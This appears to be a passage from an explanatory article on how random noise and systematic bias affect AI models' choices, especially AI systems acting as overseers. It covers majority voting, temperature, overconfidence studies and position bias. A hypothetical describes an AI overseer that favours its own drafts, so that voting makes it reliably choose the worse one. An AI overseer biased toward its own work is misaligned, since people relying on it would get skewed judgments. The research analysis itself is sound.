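| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 6.6 | 0.54 |
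| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 7.2 | 0.51 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 44.8 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.52 | 65.0 | 0.29 |

The models were usually more consistent than people, but three of the five were less consistent in the Cambridge task, where the parameter describes the size of the bets. All five models picked the likelier colour almost every time, more often than people did. Whether a model is more consistent than a person can therefore depend on which part of a decision we measure.

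Even within a column, the numbers don't measure reliability alone, because Li and colleagues also fitted the shape of each chooser's utility function. In the Iowa task, a gain ten times larger has roughly twice the utility for a typical person but nine times the utility for GPT-4o. The same consistency parameter therefore implies very different responses to the same number of points.

### Errors that repeat across samples

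If an AI overseer's answers vary at random, asking it the same question many times and taking the majority answer removes most of the variation, but not a bias that affects every answer. Suppose the overseer's log-odds of choosing A are λ(gap + b), where b is the bias. With more samples, the rate at which it chooses A approaches the value this formula implies, which still depends on b. Changing the temperature doesn't remove the bias, because it rescales the gap and the bias together.

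The models in these experiments never judged their own writing, so the results don't show whether an AI overseer would favour its own drafts. Suppose another system's draft is better by 0.5 in log-odds, but the overseer gives its own draft a bonus of 1. It then picks its own draft 62% of the time. The majority of 101 samples will favour the worse draft about 99% of the time, and at temperature 0 every answer will.

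Huang and colleagues found that majority voting can still help. They gave GPT-4o mini 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions and sampled 20 answers to each. A higher temperature reduced accuracy when they used one answer per question, but increased it when they took a vote among three or five answers.

Their theory explains how noise can add information. Suppose several advisers each see a private signal about a share. Buying is a bad bet after either signal, but only slightly bad after one of them. Perfectly rational advisers always say "sell", so nobody can tell from their advice which signals they saw. Advisers with λ = 2.5 say "buy" 27% of the time after the milder signal and less than 1% of the time after the other, so the number of "buy" answers is evidence of which signals they saw. For the same reason, an assistant learns the size of utility gaps from an overseer's mistakes.

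But the theory assumes that the advisers' signals are independent given the truth. Repeated samples from one model share the same question and the same training, so they can share a misreading. Huang and colleagues give an example about mixing two alloys. The model often calculated the correct ratio, 2:1, but the options did not include it. They listed 1:2, which was the official answer, and several wrong ratios. At temperature 0, the model chose 2:2 as the closest match in 19 of 20 answers. At temperature 1, it chose 2:2 in 16 answers and 1:2 in four. Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right, but it would lower accuracy here. A single answer at temperature 1 is right 20% of the time, while a majority of five would be right only about 6% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 0.1%.

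Errors of belief can also persist. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They tested models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with hidden reasoning switched off. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. Nearly all its decisions fit a simple rule of accepting when the estimate was above some threshold. But the estimates were too high on average, even after the models had seen themselves fail repeatedly.

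An observer who overlooked the models' overconfidence would infer the wrong objective. Suppose a model accepts contracts when it estimates its chance of success at above 60%, which implies that it weights losing a dollar 1.5 times as heavily as gaining one. If contracts at that threshold succeed 40% of the time, an observer who uses the true rate will conclude that the model weights losing a dollar only two-thirds as heavily as gaining one. The models' stated estimates could correct this error, since they predict the decisions well.

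Consulting several models instead of one would average out errors that differ between them, but some errors are common to nearly all models. Six of the seven models with public weights in Buchanan and Foster's study leaned towards the first option, and every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident. As of December 2026, none of the models in these five studies is among the strongest, and newer ones may have different biases. Swapping the order of two drafts is a simple way to check for position bias.
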